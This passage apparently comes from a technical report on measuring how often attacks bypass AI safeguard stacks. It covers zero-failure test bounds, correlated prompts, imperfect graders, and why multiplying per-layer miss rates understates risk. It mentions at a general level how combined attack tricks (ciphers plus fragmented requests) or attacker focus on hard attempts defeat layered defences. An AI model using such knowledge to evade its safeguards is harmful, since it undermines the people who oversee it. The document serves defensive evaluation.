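Each rate p then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the results. After n clean tests, its weight is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and multiplying by n + 1 makes the total probability equal 1. Adding up the weights from zero to the target rate p₀ gives the probability that the stack meets the target:

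**1 − (1 − p₀)^(n+1)**

This is the zero-failure calculation with n + 1 in place of n, so a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1% requires 2,994 clean tests, one fewer than before. Littlewood and Wright prove that the difference is exactly one test, however many failures there are.

Although the counts nearly agree, they support different claims. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a greater than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. That is a Bayesian statement, so it is only as reliable as its prior. The uniform prior is an odd description of a safeguard stack because, before any testing, it gives a 50% chance that more than half of all attempts get through and only a 0.1% chance that the stack meets a 0.1% target. A prior based on evidence about the stack could reduce the number of tests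 needed, but the evaluator would then have to defend that evidence too.

### Predicting a period longer than the test

The same prior can be used to predict future attempts. Averaging (1 − p)^m over the distribution left after n clean tests gives the probability that the next m attempts will also be clean:

**(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)**

When m is n + 1, the probability is one half, so a record without a bypass gives only even odds of another one of about the same length.

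Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument about continuously running software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. After t₀ hours without a failure, and with no earlier reason to trust the software, the chance of t more failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). Critical systems on civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For an even chance that the next billion hours would be free of failures, engineers would first need to test the software for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

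They also considered an engineer who starts with a favourable opinion of the software. In their example, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but engineers can test it for only a thousand. One prior that meets this requirement after the test already gives the software a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. A thousand hours without a failure raise that to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

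Suppose an evaluator has run 2,995 tests on a safeguard stack without a bypass and expects 100,000 attack prompts in the coming year. Under the uniform prior, the chance of a year without a bypass is 2,996/102,996, or 2.9%. The bypass rate could still be below 0.1%, because a stack with a 0.1% rate would let through about 100 of those prompts. The prior is pessimistic, so 2.9% may be too low for a carefully built stack, but the tests alone do not justify a much higher figure.

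Littlewood and Wright give similar figures for the reactor software. Passing a test of 4,602 demands would support 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will be free of failures, but only 90% confidence for the next 500 and 82% for the next 1,000. They argue that regulators should set requirements in this form because regulators care about how the system will perform. Likewise, a developer who promises no bypasses during a year should test that promise directly rather than rely on a bound on the bypass rate.

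### The Sizewell B test

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows that a test of several thousand trials can be practical. Its primary protection system uses software to shut down the reactor in an emergency. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final version went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000, at 99% confidence. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would have taken 46,050 demands. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, 1 in 10,000 was the lowest failure rate that UK nuclear industry guidelines allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software.

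The target could be this modest because the software was not the only protection. UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, a ministerial answer from 1991, describes a secondary system that did not use a computer. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives a requirement of 1 failure in 10 million demands for the Sizewell B protection system, presumably meaning both systems together. Showing that directly at 99% confidence would take about 46 million demands without a failure.

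Several features of reactor protection made the smaller test possible. Engineers could simulate realistic emergencies. The software returned to the same starting state after each shutdown, so one demand did not affect the next. Failures were also easy to recognise, because every simulated emergency should have shut the reactor down. An evaluator of a language model can start each test in a fresh conversation, but whether an answer is harmful is much less clear.

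The greatest difference is that attackers deliberately search for weaknesses in a safeguard stack, while a pipe breaks regardless of any weaknesses in the software. Ladkin and Littlewood illustrate the danger with software that has a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its safety function. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on. If that combination never occurred in past use, the record may be perfect, yet the software will fail whenever a new user happens to enter it. A working jailbreak has the same effect on a safeguard stack.

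### What the tests cost

Readers of Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper often thought it set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had set no such limit, and that the achievable figure depends on how much testing someone can pay for. They added that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now came from the testing equipment and the method of recognising failures.

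Automated testing is much cheaper than human testing under almost any plausible prices. The figures below assume that an automated attempt costs $0.05, including grading, and that a human attempt costs $25, based on a red-teamer who earns $100 an hour and makes four attempts an hour. These prices are illustrative, not market rates.

| Target rate, 95% confidence | Automated attempts | Human attempts | Human working time |
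|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 | $7,500 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | $150 | $75,000 | 750 hours |
| 0.01% | $1,500 | $750,000 | 7,500 hours |
| 0.001% | $15,000 | $7.5 million | 75,000 hours |
| 0.0001% | $150,000 | $75 million | 750,000 hours |

At these prices, an automated test for a 0.001% target costs a fifth as much as a human test for 0.1%, but its bound covers only attacks the program generates.

An evaluator with a limited budget can use both methods and report the results separately. For example, 29,956 automated tests and 299 human tests, all without a bypass, would support a bound of 0.01% against the program and 1% against the red-teamers, assuming the tests in each group are independent. Pooling them into 30,255 tests would suggest a bound of 0.01% against both, although the human tests support only 1%.

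Testing whole campaigns instead of separate prompts saves little money, but it lets red-teamers learn from each refusal and improve the next prompt, as a real attacker would. The example in the previous section converted a target of 0.01% per prompt into one of 10% per campaign, which takes 29 campaigns without a bypass to show at 95% confidence. Each campaign consists of 1,000 prompts, or 250 hours at the assumed pace. The 29 campaigns would cost $725,000, almost the same as 29,956 separate human attempts.

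## Correcting the count for related tests and wrong grades

Running 30,000 tests without a bypass supports an upper bound of 0.01% on the bypass rate only if the tests are independent and the grader recognises every bypass. Large automated tests often meet neither condition. A program may produce thousands of prompts by varying a few hundred templates. The grader is often a language model, which makes mistakes. Related prompts alone can raise the bound tenfold or more.

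### Prompts made from the same template

Suppose a program starts from 300 templates, such as a story in which a character explains how to do something dangerous, and fills each one with 100 different requests. If the stack recognises the story, it will probably stop all 100 prompts, and if it doesn't, many may get through. After the first few results from a template, the rest therefore add little information. In the extreme case, prompts from the same template always succeed or fail together, so the evaluator has effectively run 300 tests and can claim a bound no tighter than 1%.

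The *effective number of tests* is the number of independent tests that would carry the same information as the related ones:

**effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here n is the total number of tests, m is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if prompts from the same template always give the same result. When groups differ in size, their average size is a reasonable value for m.

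Statisticians call the denominator the *design effect*. It comes from the variance of a sum. The sum of m independent results has m times the variance of one result. If every two results have correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ times the variance of one result, which makes the total 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent results.

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the 30,000 prompts count as about 2,750 tests. The bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%.

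| ρ | Effective number of tests | 95% bound with no bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 15,075 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 977 | 0.31% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. At ρ = 0.1, even 300,000 prompts, 1,000 per template, count as only 2,973 independent tests. Adding new templates helps much more, since about 57,000 prompts, ten from each of 5,700 templates, would restore the bound of 0.01%.

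The formula describes variance, but a zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no bypass at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own success probability. For the example above, that model gives a bound of about 0.044%. This differs from the simpler formula's bound because ρ doesn't determine how bypasses are spread across templates. The simpler formula matches the least favourable spread, in which nearly every template yields no bypasses and a few yield about 11 each. An evaluator who knows nothing about the spread should report the higher bound.

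Tests can share more than a template, such as the harmful task or the person who wrote them. If five red-teamers each make about 60 of 299 attempts, a correlation of only 0.05 within each person's attempts reduces the total to the equivalent of about 76 independent tests and raises the bound from 1% to about 4%. When a red-teamer uses each reply to write the next prompt, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial has to use a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

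### Finding a value for ρ

A run without a bypass gives no information about ρ, because every result is the same and there is no variance to divide between and within the groups. A stack with ρ = 0 and a stack with ρ = 1 can both produce 30,000 clean tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses clustered standard errors to correct for related questions, but these don't help here because they are zero when every result is the same.

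To estimate ρ, the correlation between results from the same template, the evaluator needs a run in which some attacks succeed. The evaluator can get one by sending the same prompts to a weaker version of the system, for example with its classifiers switched off. Suppose 10% of the prompts succeed there. The variance of a single result is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If the templates' underlying success rates have a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points, the variance between templates is 0.095², or about 0.009. Dividing that by 0.09 gives a ρ of about 0.1.

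Measured correlations can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With about 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

A correlation measured on a weaker version may also be too low for the full stack. Suppose the full stack blocks every prompt from 299 of 300 templates but lets through every prompt from the last one. Its bypass rate on these prompts is 0.33% and its ρ is 1, whatever ρ was with the classifiers off. A good stack could plausibly fail this way, so the evaluator should also report the bound that counts each template as one test.

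### No bypass in 300 attempts

The same correction applies to a result from Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose seven-layer stack around Llama 2 had no bypass in 300 attempts, three on each of 100 harmful tasks. The 95% upper bound on the bypass rate would be about 1% if the three attempts on a task were independent, but about 3% if all three always had the same result, because there would then effectively be only 100 tests.

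The researchers also attacked the model three times without any safeguards, which gives some idea of the correlation. The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, an average of 0.304. Using the average gives 187 effective tests and a bound of 1.6%, while using the highest gives 149 and a bound of 2.0%. The correlations vary so widely that an estimate from a single pair of runs would be unreliable. The correlation on the complete stack could also be different, so the range from 1% to 3% is safer than any one figure within it.

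Each attempt was an automated search through about 720 candidate prompts, so the bound is a rate per search, not per prompt. It applies to tasks like these 100 and to attackers who use the same search program and budget. The stack refused all 500 harmless prompts in the study, so we can infer little from the bound about a stack that people could use.

Repeated attempts can make a published rate ambiguous even when some attacks succeed. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card gives results by prompt. If each of the four prompts produced one bad response, the rate per response was 0.24%. If all five responses to each were bad, it was 1.2%. The card doesn't contain enough information to determine the rate per response.

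### When independence is only in doubt

An evaluator may suspect that tests are related but be unable to estimate ρ. Salako and Zhao examined how much confidence a clean run can support in that case. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is higher, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes.

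The assessor states a prior for the failure rate and the probabilities that successive tests are positively or negatively related. The assessor doesn't have to specify how strong the relation is or which failure rates it goes with. Many complete sets of prior beliefs fit these statements. The main theorem identifies the set that leaves the least confidence in the target after n clean tests.

In this worst case, the systems that the assessor suspects of missing the target have perfectly related results, so one success guarantees all the rest. Such a system with a failure rate just above 0.01% passes the first test with probability of about 0.9999, and if it passes, it never fails afterwards. A system that meets the target but still has some faults is less likely to finish a longer test without a failure. As the run of successes grows, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the target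 therefore rises at first and then falls towards zero.

Salako and Zhao illustrated this with a target of 0.01% from the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor. Their three assessors were 60%, 63% and 83% confident before testing that the system met the target. Each also gave a 5% chance that the tests were positively related and a 5% chance that they were negatively related. If the assessors assumed independence, a long enough clean run would make them almost certain that the system met the target, but in the conservative analysis all three eventually lost their confidence. Only the suspicion of a positive relation mattered, because a clean run is evidence against a negative one.

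Salako and Zhao's second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), considers reactor software that may have no faults. Fault-free software can pass any number of tests, so confidence no longer falls to zero, but it still has an upper limit. That limit is about 93% for an assessor who is initially 70% sure that the software is fault-free and sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively related.

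The drop is much larger when the assessor can't assume the software might be fault-free. After 100,000 clean tests, the 99% bound is 0.0047% if the assessor treats the tests as independent. It rises to 10%, about 2,000 times as high, if the assessor gave a prior probability of just 0.35% to the tests being positively related. This applies to a safeguard stack, since nobody could plausibly claim that its learned classifiers have no faults.

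These figures are worst cases, not predictions. The model also relates each test only to the one before it, while prompts from the same template are related wherever they appear in the sequence. Running more tests without finding a failure can't remove doubts about the test itself. Salako and Zhao point out that the test cases may be unusually easy, or the procedure for recognising failures may be broken. An evaluator can check for both problems by running the same prompts and grader on a system with known weaknesses. If that run also finds no failures, something is wrong with the test.

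### Bypasses that the grader misses

If the grader detects a share s of true bypasses, called its *recall*, a stack with bypass rate p appears to have a rate of p × s. A clean run of n independent tests shows that p × s is no higher than about 3/n, so the bound on p itself is about

**3 / (n·s)**

If the grader detects only half of all bypasses, the upper bound on the bypass rate doubles. If an evaluator read 1,000 of the results that the grader passed and found them all harmless, that would only show that fewer than 0.3% were missed bypasses, which is far too weak for a target of 0.01%. It is more efficient to collect harmful answers from a weaker version of the system, have people label them, and count how many the grader flags. By the zero-failure formula, if the grader flags all of 59 independent examples, its recall is at least 95%, at 95% confidence.

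Alotaibi and Ahmed checked their grader against one person, who labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The person judged 494 harmful, and the grader had flagged 342 of those, a recall of 0.69. That recall would raise the bound for 30,000 independent clean tests from 0.01% to 0.0145%.

The 0.69 is probably too pessimistic for ordinary responses, because the researchers deliberately chose hard ones. The grader had voted five times on each response. Of the 618 chosen, 341 had split votes, 197 were responses the grader had declined to judge, and only 80 were randomly sampled from those with unanimous verdicts. The annotator was one of the researchers, and gave the same label again in 93% of the cases they relabelled later. Using the annotator's labels where available raised attack success by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard. None of this measures how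 well the grader would recognise the rare answer that gets past a much stronger stack.

Asking the same grader several times doesn't fully correct wrong grades. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the effective-number formula to repeated judgments of one item. For example, five votes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. A majority vote reduces random changes of verdict, which Alotaibi and Ahmed found in 4.7% of pairs of identical calls, but it doesn't correct mistakes the grader makes every time.

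### False alarms and refusals to grade

Suppose the stack's true bypass rate is 0.01% and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. In 30,000 tests, the grader will flag about 300 harmless results along with 3 true bypasses. An evaluator who counted every flag as a bypass would report a rate about 100 times the true one.

The evaluator could try to subtract the false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method, which starts from the relation

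**flagged share = s·p + f·(1 − p)**

where f is the share of harmless results that the grader flags. Solving for p gives (flagged share − f) / (s − f). This works for the example if f is exactly 1%. But suppose the evaluator estimated f from 1,000 harmless results, of which the grader flagged 10. The 95% interval for f then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the 303 flags could include anywhere from none to about 160 true bypasses.

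*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in s and f but can't remove it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as the grader gets worse. When bypasses are rare, it is better to have a person read every flagged result. At five minutes each, 303 results take about 25 hours.

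Some results have no grade because a model trained to avoid harmful content may decline to judge it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader, from another developer, judged 167 of these to be successful attacks. Counting the grader's refusals as harmless would have lowered measured attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for the affected safeguards. Most attacks in this test succeeded, so the responses a grader refuses to judge from a stronger stack may include far fewer successful attacks.

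An evaluator can't call a run clean until someone has read the results the grader declined to judge. If the grader flags nothing in 30,000 independent tests but declines to judge 20 results, the upper bound on the bypass rate could be as high as 0.10%, because all 20 might be bypasses.

### Reporting the corrected bound

The following steps turn a run with no confirmed bypass into a bound that another evaluator can check.

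1. **Groups.** List what the tests share, such as templates, tasks or red-teamers, and give the number of groups and the number of tests in each. If the tests share several things, use the grouping that leaves the fewest effective tests.
2. **Effective number.** Give ρ and the run that it came from, then calculate the effective number. Calculate the bound again with each group as one test.
3. **Grader check.** Report how many known bypasses the grader saw, how many it flagged and who labelled them. Have a person read every flagged result and every result that the grader declined to judge.
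4. **Corrected bound.** Divide the bound from the effective number by the lowest plausible recall. Report the original counts next to it.

The last step combines two uncertain quantities, so each needs 97.5% confidence to give 95% overall. This changes the 3 in the bound to about 3.7. If the grader flags all 100 bypasses in a set of independent known bypasses, its recall is at least 96.4% at 97.5% confidence. For the 30,000 prompts with ρ = 0.1, the bound is 3.7 / (2,752 × 0.964), or about 0.14%. The evaluator could then report: "We found no bypass in 30,000 prompts from 300 templates. With 95% confidence, the bypass rate for prompts of this kind is at most 0.14% if the correlation within templates is 0.1, and at most 1.3% if each template counts as one test."

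## Multiplying per-layer results and what it assumes

After corrections for related prompts and an imperfect grader, 30,000 end-to-end tests without a bypass supported an upper bound of only 0.14% on the bypass rate. An evaluator who multiplies per-layer results can report a figure hundreds of times lower after a few hundred tests of each layer. Almost all of that reduction comes from assuming that the layers miss attacks independently.

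### One in a million from 900 tests

Suppose an evaluator tests three layers on 300 attempts each and sees no misses. Each layer's miss rate then has a 95% upper bound of about 1%, and the product of the three bounds is one in a million. End-to-end tests would need about 3 million attempts without a bypass to support the same figure.

One fault in this calculation is easy to correct. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong can be about 14%. To be 95% confident that all three are right, we need about 98.3% confidence in each. That raises each bound to 1.36% and the product to 2.5 in a million.

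This correction is cautious. An evaluator who needs a bound only on the product could claim 0.04 in a million. For the product to be higher, the three miss rates would have to add up to more than 1%, and the chance of 900 clean tests would then be less than 5%. Either way, the figure is tiny if the layers are independent.

Without independence, the same tests support a bound of only about 1%, or 10,000 in a million, because the only certainty is that the stack misses no more than its best layer does. The bound stays at 1% if all three layers were tested on the same 300 attempts. If each was tested on a different 300 from the same population, the bound drops to 0.33%, because the stack would have stopped all 900 attempts.

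Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) note in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* that if parts failed independently, engineers could build arbitrarily reliable systems from arbitrarily unreliable parts. Under that assumption, twenty filters that each miss half of all attempts would together let through about one in a million.

### The term that separate tests leave out

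The exact probability that three layers all miss an attempt is

**P(miss 1) × P(miss 2 given miss 1) × P(miss 3 given miss 1 and miss 2)**

This is the *chain rule* of probability, which doesn't require independence. A composed estimate replaces the two conditional terms with P(miss 2) and P(miss 3), the rates at which layers 2 and 3 miss attempts in general.

An evaluator who tests layer 2 on unfiltered attempts measures P(miss 2). Most of those attempts would not reach layer 2 in the assembled stack, because layer 1 would stop them. If layer 1 misses 1% of attempts, only about three in a set of 300 help estimate P(miss 2 | miss 1). For layer 3, only attempts that get past both earlier layers are relevant, and a set of 300 may well contain none.

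The overall miss rate of layer 2 is a weighted average:

**P(miss 2) = 0.01 × P(miss 2 given miss 1) + 0.99 × P(miss 2 given that layer 1 catches it)**

If layer 1 misses 1% of attempts and layer 2 misses exactly the same ones, layer 2's overall miss rate is also 1%, which looks excellent, but layer 2 adds no protection. The evaluator would have to record which attempts layer 1 missed to notice this.

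### Why some attempts beat every layer

Layers that share no code, training data or method can still fail in ways that aren't independent, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied systems in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote of the answers. For each input, they considered the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so the programs don't fail independently even when the programmers are chosen independently.

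The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Let q be the probability that a layer misses a particular attempt, so that hard attempts have a high q. Suppose two layers find the same attempts hard but have nothing else in common, so that on any single attempt their misses are independent. The probability that both miss it is q². Averaged over all attempts, this is

**E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q)**

where E is the average over attempts and Var is the variance. E[q] is each layer's miss rate, so E[q]² is the composed estimate. The variance is never negative, so the true joint rate is always at least as high as the product. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two are equal only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

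Suppose 10% of attempts are hard, and each layer misses half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each layer's miss rate is then 5%, and the product for two layers is 0.25%. But a quarter of the hard attempts get past both layers, so the joint miss rate is 2.5%. The variance term in the formula accounts for the 2.25 percentage point difference. Any attempt that gets past layer 1 must be hard, so layer 2 has a 50% chance of missing it, not 5%.

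Each layer misses 5% of attempts overall in every row below. Multiplication gives 0.25% for two layers and 0.0125% for three.

| How hard the attempts are | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| All have a 5% chance of beating a layer | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| Half have a 2% chance, half have 8% | 0.34% | 0.026% |
| One in ten has a 50% chance, the rest none | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| One in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% |

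Moderate variation causes little error, at least with two layers. The large errors come from a small group of attempts that get past most layers, and the error grows with each layer added. In the third row, adding a third layer only halves the bypass rate, while multiplication assumes it cuts the rate by a factor of twenty.

Attempts that get past every layer can make the product far too low even when they are too rare to appear in the tests. Suppose one attempt in a thousand gets past every layer, and every layer blocks the rest. If three layers are tested on the same 300 attempts, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 gets through. All three layers then look perfect, and the evaluator reports a product of about one in a million when the stack's true bypass rate is one in a thousand.

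*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* acknowledges that this model's results depend on the variance, which is difficult to estimate in practice. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why multiplication fails than for calculating a corrected figure.

Independence also depends on the population of attacks. If an attacker in the 10% example learns to send only hard attempts, difficulty no longer varies and the layers miss independently. Multiplication then gives the correct joint miss rate, but each layer now misses 50% of attempts instead of the 5% the evaluator measured on the original population, so the joint rate is 25%.

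### When different designs do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions of a program come from the same pool of programmers, so an input that is hard for one version is hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, and found that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that two different layers miss a particular attempt, their joint miss rate is

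**E[q₁q₂] = E[q₁] × E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂)**

Unlike a variance, the covariance (Cov) can be negative, and the stack then does better than multiplication predicts.

For example, suppose 10% of attempts hide the request in a cipher, and the input classifier misses half of these. Another 10% ask for the answer in harmless-looking fragments, and the output classifier misses half of those. If each classifier catches everything else, each has a 5% miss rate, but no attempt gets past both. The product of the miss rates is 0.25% and the joint miss rate is zero, so the covariance is −0.25%.

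This advantage can disappear when someone combines the two tricks. Attempts that use both the cipher and the fragments might succeed 25% of the time. An evaluator who tested only one trick at a time would have measured a negative covariance and reported a bypass rate of zero.

Littlewood and colleagues accept that deliberately different designs may achieve independence or better. But it is hard to estimate how much independence a specific system has achieved before anyone relies on it, and they report that research had found no simple way to put an upper limit on the correlation between failures. Some industries instead use rules of thumb, such as setting the lowest failure probability that engineers may claim for any redundant system, or the lowest probability that the second program fails once the first has. Littlewood and colleagues say these rules rest on consensus and may lack a solid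 scientific basis, and that there is comparatively little experience on which to base such a consensus for software.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that engineers can't establish independence by experiment when the required failure rate is very low. Their examples come from software such as flight control, which might be allowed to fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion.

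The argument starts from the limits of testing the whole system. One copy of a system that met the reliability requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. In one experiment, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98% to 0.08% as engineers removed faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

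The calculated benefit of redundancy depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose three versions of a program vote, and the system fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures aren't independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

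The exact formula for this system includes the probability that two given versions fail together as a separate term, not multiplied by anything small. So if the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair of versions must fail together at least that rarely. Measuring a rate that low takes as much testing as the whole system would have needed.

A shorter test can't establish that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose joint failures instead occur once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test the system for 100 years and would most likely see none. If they took this as evidence of independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

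Experiments can refute independence when joint failures are frequent enough to observe, as one experiment with 27 versions of a program did, but they can't confirm it when joint failures are too rare to observe. The same is true of safeguards. If two layers each miss 1% of attempts, checking that they jointly miss no more than 0.01% takes 29,956 attempts against both layers without a joint miss, the same number needed to show a bypass rate of 0.01% directly.

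Supporters of redundant software hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Engineers already made a similar assumption about hardware, where separate power supplies and electrical isolation make it reasonable to expect processors to fail independently. Butler and Finelli reply that physical laws govern hardware failures, while programming errors come from human reasoning. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the stronger answer because it predicts dependent failures even when the teams are completely separate.

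A better defence is that the evaluator doesn't have to assume exact independence. With two layers that each miss 1%, a cautious evaluator could assume that layer 2 misses up to 10% of the attempts that beat layer 1, ten times its ordinary rate. The composed estimate is then 0.1% instead of 0.01%. This is far more sensible than plain multiplication, but the 10% needs evidence too. To support it at 95% confidence, layer 2 must stop all of 29 attempts that beat layer 1. Finding those 29 takes about 2,900 tries, nearly as many as the 2,995 needed to test the 0.1% figure end to end. Assuming the 10% rate therefore saves work only if the evaluator has an easier way to collect attempts that beat layer 1.

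Butler and Finelli also considered general models of dependence. Engineers could calibrate such a model at failure rates high enough to observe, but using it at much lower rates would again be extrapolation. Checking the model at those rates would require testing many redundant systems for more than 100,000 years each.

Their argument is weaker where tests are fast and the target is less extreme. They calculate that a system that receives one input a month could be tested to the one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Automated attacks on a safeguard stack are also fast, and an evaluator who can run the 3 million attacks needed for a one-in-a-million target does not need to multiply per-layer results. Few evaluators could pay for 3 million human attempts, but testing whether the layers fail independently against human attackers would take just as many.

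### A current example: CivicShield

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots. One calculation is for an attacker who moves towards a harmful request over many messages and faces four of the layers. Patil estimates those layers' miss rates from published literature.

| Layer | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| Semantic firewall, which judges what each message means | 30% |
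| State machine, which adds up risk over the conversation | 15% |
| Anomaly detector, which looks for unusual conversations | 20% |
| Human review | 5% |

The product is 0.045%. Patil justifies the 5% miss rate for human reviewers by saying that they catch most flagged cases. But an attempt that has beaten the other three layers probably has no flag, so a reviewer would see it only if the topic alone triggered a review. The chain rule requires the probability that reviewers miss an attempt that all the other layers have missed, which could be close to 100%. Without the reviewers, the product is 0.9%, twenty times as high.

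Patil recognises that the three automated layers all depend on the meaning of the text and may fail together. The first adjustment for this is a formula that moves from the product towards the miss rate of the worst layer as an assumed correlation r rises from 0 to 1:

**adjusted rate = (product)^(1−r) × (worst layer's miss rate)^r**

The published results don't match the formula.

| Assumed correlation | Published result | Result from the formula |
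|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

Using the worst layer in the formula is also a mistake. If the four miss rates are correct for all attempts, the stack can't miss more than its *best* layer does, which is 5%. The published 8.2% is therefore impossible, as is the 30% that the formula gives at full correlation. Eckhardt and Lee had already questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could describe failures whose likelihood varies between inputs.

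A second adjustment uses the idea of a *common cause* from reliability engineering, meaning a single event that defeats several safeguards at once. Patil sets the common-cause fraction at no more than 15%, because about one of the eight attack families in the study works regardless of the detection method. The number of families is weak evidence for that limit, since one family could account for most of the attempts that get through.

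Patil then gives an upper bound on the combined miss rate, which for two layers is

**p₁·p₂ × exp(ω·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)))**

Here ω is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the information that the two layers use. Two identical layers have an overlap of 1 and miss the same attempts, so if each misses 5%, the true joint rate is also 5%. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.26%. The exact relation for two layers multiplies the square root by the correlation and adds the result to the product. In Patil's formula, the square root is part of an exponent and raises the product by only about 5%.

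Patil also simulated simplified versions of four automated layers. On 20 attacks that combined several techniques, the layers missed 40%, 30%, 20% and 30%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.72%, but 2 of the 20 attacks, or 10%, got past all four layers. Twenty is a small sample, yet if 0.72% were the true rate, two or more misses would occur in fewer than 1% of such tests.

A larger set gives a clearer example of a conditional term. On 416 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the semantic firewall missed 121 and the anomaly detector flagged about 70. If the two layers' misses were independent, the detector would have caught about 20 of the firewall's 121 misses, but the published rates imply that it caught only one. This is probably because several of the detector's inputs are scores that the firewall also uses. Patil says that the theoretical estimates need empirical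 validation and proposes measuring how the layers' failures are correlated.

### Layers without a miss rate of their own

Some layers have no separate miss rate to multiply. CivicShield's outer filter decodes disguised text before passing a message on, so the semantic firewall's miss rate on raw prompts differs from its miss rate in the stack. Another layer uses several models to check each other's answers, but it runs only on the queries that earlier layers flag as risky, an estimated 5–10% of the total. Its miss rate therefore depends on thresholds in other parts of the system.

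The problem is greater for a layer that doesn't pass or stop anything but changes how the model writes its answer, such as by adding a safety instruction to the prompt. Suppose a model answers 40% of harmful attempts without the instruction and 10% with it. An evaluator might call this a miss rate of 25% (10/40) and multiply it by the results for other layers. If another model answered 4% of the attempts with or without the instruction, the same layer would have a "miss rate" of 100%.

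The ratio can exceed 100%. If a filter decodes a request that the model could not otherwise read, the model may answer more harmful attempts with the filter than without it. A miss rate is a probability and cannot exceed 100%, so this ratio is not a miss rate.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring the model and everything that changes its input or its writing together as one layer. The chain rule then applies to that combined layer and the remaining filters, as long as the evaluator tests each one on the text that reaches it.

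## What happened when both estimates were made for the same stack

When failures are common enough to count, researchers can calculate a composed estimate and check it against the real joint failure rate. They did this for redundant software in the 1980s and for AI safeguards in 2026. The composed estimate was usually too low, in one case by a factor of about 90. It was roughly right for pairs of safeguards that work in very different ways, although nobody was trying to beat those pairs.

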